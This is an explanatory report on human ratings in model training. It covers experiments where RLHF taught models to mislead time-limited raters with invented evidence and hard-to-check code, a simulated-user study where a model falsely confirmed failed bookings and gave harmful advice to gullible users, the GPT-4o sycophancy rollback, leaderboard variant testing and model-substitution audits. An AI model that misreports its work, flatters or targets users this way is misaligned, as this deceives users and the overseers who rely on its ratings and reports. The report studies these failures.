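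Irrational raters also make it harder to say when hiding information is harmful. Emmons and colleagues show that if a person makes more mistakes with complete information, an assistant that shares all of the person's goals may have reason to withhold some of it. Omitting details from a log is therefore not deceptive in itself. Lang and colleagues call a policy deceptive only if, compared with another policy, it makes raters overestimate its work more and gains a higher J_obs.

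Developers could also reduce the guessing instead of modelling it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining expensive ratings based on full observation with cheaper ones based on partial observation, or letting raters question the model about what it did, which requires a way to get truthful answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) propose showing raters plausible simulated consequences of an output before they judge it. In the installation example, the rater might watch the user try to open the program and fail. In their analysis, this reduces the model's influence over ratings even when the simulation comes from the model's own picture of the world. But it would do little to help the rater judge the installation if the program always opened in the simulation.

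## Have models trained on such ratings misled their raters?

Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that training can reward a model for making its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation. Two experiments from 2024 tested for this in language models. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' ratings. Raters' mistakes alone don't show that training made the problem worse, and even if it did, the model may not have intended to deceive anyone.

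### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' outputs from before and after RLHF. They used Llama 2 for reading comprehension and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. Both models were small even then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

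The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot, raters had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's results correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as people's judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

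For the evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, using 250 sampled questions per task. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, but the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

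These raters were probably better than average. Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers and 20 students, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a trial round. They also paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
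| Reading, reward model trained on similar answers | +6.0 points | Little or no gain | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | Little or no gain | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters already accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs before RLHF, and they accepted many more afterwards. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. However, there were only about 100 such questions per task.

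In the first row of the table, almost all the added approval went to wrong answers. Let a be the change in the share of all answers that were wrong but approved, and r the change in the share that were right but rejected. Approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so a − r = 11.2. The raters' error rate rose by 7.4 points, so a + r = 7.4. Together these give a = 9.3 and r = −1.9, so wrong answers account for 9.3 of the 9.4 points of added approval.

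Raters put at least as much effort into judging the later outputs. The freelancers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the raters in every row, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models did get better at the tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing therefore depends heavily on what the reward doesn't measure.

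### How wrong outputs got past the raters

Before training, the reading model already invented evidence for its answers, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and raters noticed this. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

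The model also quoted real passages selectively. A rater who checks such a quotation will find it in the text, but may not have time to find the paragraph that contradicts it.

After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Wen and colleagues describe two wrong programs for the same problem. The one written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The one written after training passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

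The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so it could be expected to write programs that pass them. More surprisingly, some wrong programs also passed three to five tests that raters invented during the evaluation. The raters' tests were probably similar to the easy ones in training, because the researchers had designed the reward to imitate how raters check programs.

### What the reward model could not see

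In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on the reading experiment, published a critique of it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the text the question was about. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

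The model being trained also didn't see most of the text. The code cut off each text after a few hundred tokens, and when Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened texts, it judged that about 88% didn't contain enough to answer the question. A model trained on such texts can't learn to answer most questions correctly, but it can still learn to argue well for a guess. When the critics reran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

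They then repaired the setup for the reward model trained on Arena votes. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

According to the critique, the missing text was entirely responsible for the original problem, but the critique's own results don't quite support this. Another run used the new model and prompts without the text. Correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts had already stopped the fall. The fall was only 1.8 points in the original and was never the main finding. A model that stays at chance while its arguments earn higher rewards could still mislead people more often.

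Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how many of the repaired model's wrong answers raters would have accepted. They also didn't retrain the programming model, but they point out that the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, the programming result is less vulnerable to their criticism, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the programs.

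Wen and colleagues replied that they had built the flaws into the rewards on purpose. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long text either, and that shortening texts is common in popular training software. They also said they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. But the paper had presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and it doesn't discuss the missing text, although a table in the appendix lists the inputs without it.

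The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a developer gives its reward model the relevant documents, but it is more useful as an example of partial observation. A judge that never saw the text rewarded arguments for how they sounded. People who had the text, but only three minutes to use it, then accepted more wrong answers. Developers risk creating the same conditions when they train on ratings of web-based answers from people who never saw the web pages.

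### Training on simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading outputs, but they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how much this happens with paid raters. They treat feedback from a product's users as a separate case. Carroll had already co-written a study of that kind of feedback.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations from the updated model.

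One of their four scenarios closely resembles the software installation example in Lang and colleagues' theory. A user asks the model to book a flight or other ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it questioned whether the user should travel, for example because of the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

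A real traveller would eventually discover that a confirmation was false. But a thumbs-up given straight after the conversation would already be in the training data, and the discovery wouldn't change it.

In the other scenarios, the model learned to agree with extreme political opinions, leave out the dangers of something the user was considering, and encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use. These results depend on how the researchers set up the simulated users. Williams and colleagues concede that one scenario was unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and so gave higher ratings later in the conversation.

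Another experiment dropped the assumption that every user rewards bad advice. Users discussed their problems with the chatbot as if with a therapist, and each conversation came with a short description of the user's character. Only users described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions contained less obvious clues than the word "gullible".

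Paid raters are harder to target like this because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output, so training can favour only what works on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, since what they type can reveal something about them.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples from safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

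The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false confirmations, but training still rewarded the model for not mentioning the error, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Each such reply can look like friendly advice, so it was harder for the filter to detect.

The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their results show that this kind of training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness that only a small minority of users share. The researchers didn't test real users, which they say would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so the results can't show how many people would reward such replies.

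### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, user feedback played a part in a problem with a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thought these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

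The account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To measure the ratings' contribution, it would have had to train the same update with and without them, and the account doesn't describe such a test.

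Before release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of ChatGPT users received the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers had spent considerable time talking to the model and said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

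The company trusted the users' positive response over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

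On 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the A/B test looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- Announcements would cover even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

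The company made these promises within a week of withdrawing the update, so the post can't show whether it kept them. The promise about blocking releases is the most important, because OpenAI released the model despite its testers' warning. A new sycophancy test would have given the company a score to compare with the A/B results, but someone would still have needed to decide which mattered more.

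This episode is weaker evidence that raters make mistakes than the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who could check each judgment against a known answer. A user who liked a flattering reply may have reported that reaction accurately. OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' enjoyment of individual replies as evidence that the model behaved well overall.

### Why ratings of single replies miss patterns

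A rater who sees one agreeable reply usually can't tell whether the model agreed because the user was right. Suppose a candid model agrees with its users in 60% of conversations and a sycophantic one in 90%. Under Bayes' rule, a rater who sees a model agree once should multiply the odds that it is sycophantic by only 90/60, or 1.5. A rater who sees it agree in ten out of ten unrelated conversations should multiply them by 1.5^10, or about 58.

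Because training combines many ratings, it can pick up a preference too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 52% of the time. In 100 comparisons, chance can easily move the result by 10 points in either direction, so a researcher reading them would see nothing unusual. In 100,000, chance rarely moves it by more than about 0.3 points. A reward model trained on that many comparisons can learn to favour agreement, even though no single rating looks wrong.

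A large A/B test may not reveal the problem either. OpenAI's test combined feedback from many conversations, but it measured how much people liked the replies and how much they used the model. If people like being agreed with, adding more people to the test makes the misleading result more precise without correcting it. OpenAI acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to measure sycophancy.

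Reviewers can also easily miss patterns that affect only a few users. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no affected users. On average the reviewer would see two, and might dismiss them as isolated mistakes. To recognise targeting, the reviewer would have to compare the advice that different kinds of people received for the same problem.

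Williams and colleagues made that comparison by giving the model nearly identical conversations that differed only in the user's character. A developer could test for sycophancy similarly by having one user argue for a claim and another argue against it. If the model tells both that they are right, at least one reply is misleading, even if each user would have rated their own reply highly. Raters would need to see both conversations, or at least answer a question about the pair, because neither reply alone contains the evidence.

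Some harm also appears only after the rating. A reply that encourages someone to quit a job in anger may get a thumbs-up that afternoon, even if the person regrets quitting a month later. Showing the rater more of the conversation wouldn't help, because the consequences hadn't happened yet.

### Did the models intend to deceive anyone?

Neither experiment establishes that the models intended to deceive. Some of a model's outputs happen to hide an error, and if those earn better ratings, training makes similar outputs more common, even if the model has no goal concerning what raters believe. When Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended", they mean that the developers didn't intend it, which leaves open whether the model did.

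The most suggestive evidence comes from a hidden scratchpad in which Williams and colleagues had a trained model write its reasoning before replying to users in the therapy scenario. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it also described manipulating or deceiving the user, supposedly for the user's benefit. In rare cases the stated motive was openly harmful.

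The researchers drew no firm conclusion about whether the model intended to manipulate. Such notes would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written them, but earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at an answer. The researchers also had not used a scratchpad during training, and they suspect that the model had absorbed the justifications it gave to users and repeated them in the scratchpad.

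Wen and colleagues instead used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could almost perfectly detect faulty code from a model that they had deliberately trained to sabotage programs when it saw a certain trigger. On the RLHF-trained programming model, the probe did little better than guessing. This result doesn't rule out intentional deception, because a probe that recognises one kind of deception may miss another. The earlier success in detecting deliberately trained sabotage therefore provides little reassurance about ordinary training.

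The experiments also differ in what the model could have known. In the booking scenario, the model had received the error message, so confirming the booking contradicted what it had been told. In the reading experiment, the shortened texts usually didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The model's false arguments there look more like bluffing than lying, since it usually couldn't have known that its answer was wrong.

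## What if the version that was rated is not the version released?

In the last week of April 2025, the name GPT-4o referred to at least three different systems. OpenAI released an update that flattered users, changed its system prompt a few days later, and then went back to the previous version. A user who pressed thumbs-up on the Saturday and one who did so the following Wednesday were rating different systems, but a log that recorded only the product name would not distinguish their ratings. Even if both users judged their answers perfectly, their combined ratings would not accurately describe either version.

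### One name, several systems

The answer a rater sees depends on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt, the available tools, and settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. Developers sometimes release a new checkpoint (a saved state of the model from later in training) under the old name. Companies that run models may also quantise them, storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Some products use a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each prompt.

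Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Between January and March 2025, they found separate entries on the site for three dated versions of "chatgpt-4o-latest" and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Someone who reads that "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" ranks highly may not know which entry has that rank.

The difference can be substantial when a product uses a router to divide prompts between models. Suppose the product's large model wins 60% of comparisons with a rival and its small model wins 45%. If raters see only the large model, the product leads by about 70 points on the chess rating scale. If the router later sends a random 40% of users' prompts to the small model, the win rate falls to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%, a lead of about 28 points. The ratings were accurate for the large model, but they overstate the released product's lead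 by about 42 points.

Safety tests face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same network range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The first succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 6 of 10. These runs measured capability rather than raters' opinions, but someone who knows only the product name still can't tell which result applies. The second checkpoint may not have been more capable, because if the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 37% of the time.

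### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. This confused users, who didn't find it better than models ranked below it, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The report repeats a possible explanation from the technology news site TechCrunch, which is that Meta had given Arena a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

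The leaderboard listed the rated version as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. It also added the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and said it was updating its rules.

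The voters compared anonymous answers, following the site's instructions, and may have made no mistakes. Their votes were evidence about the model that wrote those answers, and it was wrong to treat the score as a measure of the released Maverick. Tuning a model for conversation can make people prefer its replies without improving, for instance, the code it writes, so there was little reason to expect the score to carry over. Leaderboard readers could see from the word "Experimental" in the name that the rated version might differ from the released one, but the name didn't specify how.

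### The private variants

Singh and colleagues describe what happened on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site. They began their audit after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones, and they disclose this interest in the paper.

Their data cover about 2 million comparisons, 243 public models and 42 developers. Arena appeared to remove comparisons with unreleased models from the data it shared, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. A script asked the anonymous models who they were, then asked an easy question and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so these votes should not have affected the rankings.

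The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. One variant attributed to Meta, called "polus", identified itself as "Llama, trained by Meta".

These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them. The researchers attributed three of the 43 Meta variants to the company on the basis of a single answer each. Several of Arena's own experimental routers identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model, and the researchers reassigned them only because they knew about Arena's project. They couldn't identify the developers of 14 other private models. Meta's total could therefore be slightly too high or too low, but the company almost certainly tested a large number of variants, because many of them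 gave the same answer dozens of times.

Developers received the private scores and could choose which variant to release, while the public saw only the score of the released model. Singh and colleagues call this selective disclosure. They couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't establish that Meta chose the highest-scoring variant, but they could calculate how much a developer would gain by doing so.

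### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 19.5 points too high. The chance that all 27 stay below that is 0.975^27, or about 50%, so the best score has about a 50% chance of being at least that much too high. On average, the best score is about 20 points too high.

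| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

An error of 20 points is slightly larger than the gap between Arena's top two text models in October 2026.

Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the error and N is the number of variants. It gives 26 points for this example, which is an upper bound on the average rather than the exact value. They also estimate that the error after n votes between evenly matched models is about 347/√n points. The error is therefore 10 points after about 1,200 votes, slightly more than the 1,000 Arena requires. After 3,000 votes the error is 6.3 points, and the best of 27 variants looks about 13 points too strong.

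Fresh votes reduce the exaggeration. If Arena collects another 1,200 votes on the chosen variant and pools them with the first 1,200, the average exaggeration falls from 20 points to 10. With nine times as many fresh votes as old ones, it falls to 2. Discarding the old votes would remove it immediately, but the score would be noisier at first. Fresh votes can't correct a version mismatch, though, because even a million more votes on an experimental model would only make that model's score more precise.

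In practice, variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, in addition to the measurement error of 10. The best measured score among 27 would then be about 45 points above the average variant's true score. About 36 of those points would reflect a real tendency to win more votes, and about 9 would be luck. A competitor with equally good variants but only one test could not choose among them this way.

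### The simulation and the live test

In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the true scores of a developer's variants averaged 1200, and testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. But a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from ten variants. The result depends heavily on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points.

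They also tested the effect on Arena in March 2025 by entering the same small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Luck can easily move a model several places, but this test doesn't show how much a developer would usually gain.

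A second pair consisted of two checkpoints of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, which is more than chance usually produces, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. Cohere had considered both checkpoints strong candidates for release, and its choice between them could change the released model's leaderboard rank by up to nine places.

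Private tests also give developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a language model, varying how much of the training material came from Arena. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena material to 49.9% when Arena supplied 70% of it. Between the same two copies, the score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests that developers can make a model better at Arena's kind of prompts without making it better in general. But human voters might not have favoured the Arena-trained copies as strongly as the AI judge did.

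### Arena's reply

In its published reply, Arena objected that the simulated gain came from an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. By its own analysis, private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as fresh votes arrive. Applying Singh and colleagues' error estimate to 50 equally good variants gives a similar figure, 14 points. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how many points luck adds, and the much larger numbers in the paper come mostly from assumed differences between variants.

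Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so chance can explain the difference between their scores. But a developer can still gain an advantage by choosing the higher-scoring one, because even equally good models can get different scores.

When the variants really differ, Arena thinks it is good that the site helps developers find the best one. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes a similar statement that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The argument is reasonable if the developer releases the winning variant and voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. It is much less convincing when voters lack the evidence to judge an answer, because a developer who tests many variants may then select the one whose errors are hardest to notice.

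The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing was secret or unfair. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if Arena had capacity. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier policy had apparently not made this clear.

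### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, allow only publicly available models on the leaderboard. A developer may release a model early on Arena, but must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. The public version must follow within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds that the versions differ, it removes the model until it can be evaluated again. These rules address the kind of mismatch that occurred with Llama 4.

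If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. In its reply, Arena said it planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies however many models the developer tested, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

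The rules follow some of the recommendations by Singh and colleagues but not the most important one, that every variant's score should be public.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the results of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, within the capacity of Arena's system, with no stated number |
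| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age or cheaper, better alternatives, with no quotas |
| Choose pairs of models so that votes reduce uncertainty as quickly as possible | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List every model removed from the comparisons | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

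A developer can't stop the test of a model that is already public, so it can't suppress that model's score if it is bad. Every comparison must include at least one public model, but up to 80% can also include an unreleased variant, whose score the voters never see. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests, so they can use data from a withdrawn variant to improve the next one.

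Even if the rated and released versions have identical weights, their system prompts may differ. Developers can choose the system prompt that Arena uses, and the rules don't require them to publish it or use it in their own products. A prompt asking for warmer or more detailed replies could change the votes, and people who later use the model without that prompt would get different replies from the ones raters saw. The rules also don't describe any routine check that the rated and released versions match.

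### Checking which model an API serves

Researchers have developed such checks for a related problem. Many people use models through an API, a service that lets their software send prompts to a model on another company's computers. They can't see whether the company runs the advertised model or a cheaper one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a statistical test to check this.

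The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting several answers to each. Because models choose words partly at random, the answers will differ even if the models are the same. The test therefore measures how much pairs of answers overlap, by counting the positions at which they contain the same character or token. It then calculates

distance = overlap within the trusted answers + overlap within the API's answers − 2 × overlap between the two groups,

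where each overlap is an average. Suppose pairs of trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, pairs of API answers at 14, and mixed pairs at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If both groups came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To find out whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the groups and recalculate it.

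With about 250 answers from each source, the test caught alterations such as quantisation or a hidden watermark a median of 77.4% of the time across the cases tested. It was much worse at detecting a switch from full to half precision. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it caught some replacements only about 75% of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services run by nine companies that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published, including every Perplexity service they tested. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said they hadn't shared the results with any of the companies before publication. Ratings of the original model may not apply to a service that failed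 the audit, though failing doesn't prove that the company swapped the model or that its answers were worse. Quantisation, a watermark or an incorrectly implemented setting could also cause a failure.

In a study of how audits fail, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised versions. Accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing, so software that easily distinguishes one company's models from another's can completely miss this kind of change. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either, because it rarely names more than its family and developer, and a system prompt can tell it to claim a different identity. The method Singh and colleagues used to identify Arena's private variants has a similar weakness, since a developer could have instructed its variants not to reveal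 who made them.

A company that wants to deceive auditors can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, which weakens the statistical signal, or recognise common test questions and send those to the genuine one. Cai and colleagues also found that the test by Gao and colleagues detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Checking the probabilities a model assigns to each word gives stronger evidence, but many companies don't provide them. Secure hardware could in principle prove which model is running, if companies agreed to use it.

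More recent audits examine relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini from one unofficial reseller gave answers statistically different from those of the official models on two sets of test questions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't prove a service is genuine, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

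Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use very short prompts, such as a request to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models tend to have favourites, so the distribution of their choices can identify them. The audit uses five such prompts and 250 requests in total, and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed. For each prompt, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services behaved identically. It then combines the five p-values with a method called the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, the formula is

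T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)), and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

If four prompts give unremarkable p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 but the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. One prompt on which the models clearly differ can therefore be enough to detect a substitution. The test had high detection rates across 240 possible substitutions among 16 models.

It can also raise an alarm when only the model's configuration has changed. This is a false alarm for a customer checking whether a relay has swapped the model. But it may be useful to someone who wants to apply a human rating to a released product, because a different system prompt or setting can also change what people think of the answers.

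A leaderboard could use these methods to compare the version that raters saw with the version the public receives. It would need to keep a sample of the rated version's answers and a record of its configuration. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from an API as the reference to detect later changes. Without a saved sample, outsiders have nothing to compare the released version with once the developer replaces the rated one, and private variants may never become available outside the leaderboard.

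## What are paid raters told about the model and the purpose of the job?

Many paid raters never learn which version of a model they are rating, so they can't check whether the company released it. Some don't even know which company the work is for. AI developers often find raters through other firms. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters to Google. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge and Scale AI's Outlier among the platforms that recruit specialists for AI laboratories. A few internal documents about this work have leaked, but most of the other evidence is testimony from workers, many of them anonymous because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

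### The client, the product and the version

Raters at large contractors often know the client. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes about 1,400 GlobalLogic raters working on Google products such as the chatbot Gemini. *This is Capitalism* (Luciana, 2026) covers outsourced data work for Apple in Spain. In *Behind the Face of AI* (2026), Clara and B, two anonymous trainers in France, say only that they work through Outlier for "a large social media company", though they may know its name and be unable to publish it. The last two accounts belong to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces.

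Freelancers on open platforms can know much less. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that job listings commonly omit the final client and identify a project only by a short description or nickname. One project, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos resembling security-camera footage, with no indication of who wanted them. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia, who often had no way of knowing which companies they were labelling for, or whether a person or an AI agent was assessing their work. These reports cover data work in general, including collecting and labelling images, so people who rate chatbot answers may be better informed.

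Even raters who know the client and the product may not know which version they are rating. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, Kirn Gill II describes rating Google search results through the contractor Telus. He sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. He knows who wants the comparison and roughly why, and he could judge the results just as well without knowing which version is newer.

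### OpenAI's leaked guides

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and the rating system that OpenAI's contractors use to judge ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor picks a task, reads the user's prompt, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. A reviewer can tell from the summary whether the contractor misunderstood the request.

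These contractors know a good deal about the purpose of their work. The documents show that they are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as a person. But the documents don't specify which model OpenAI is training, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, a Romanian-language summary of Cox's report.

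The contractors also get some of the context that raters usually lack. They can see whole conversations and sometimes a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT, which may mention where the user lives. OpenAI says it first filters personal information out of the conversations, but warns that the filter can miss private details or remove too much. If it removes too much, a rater might have to judge an answer about tenancy law without knowing which country the user lives in.

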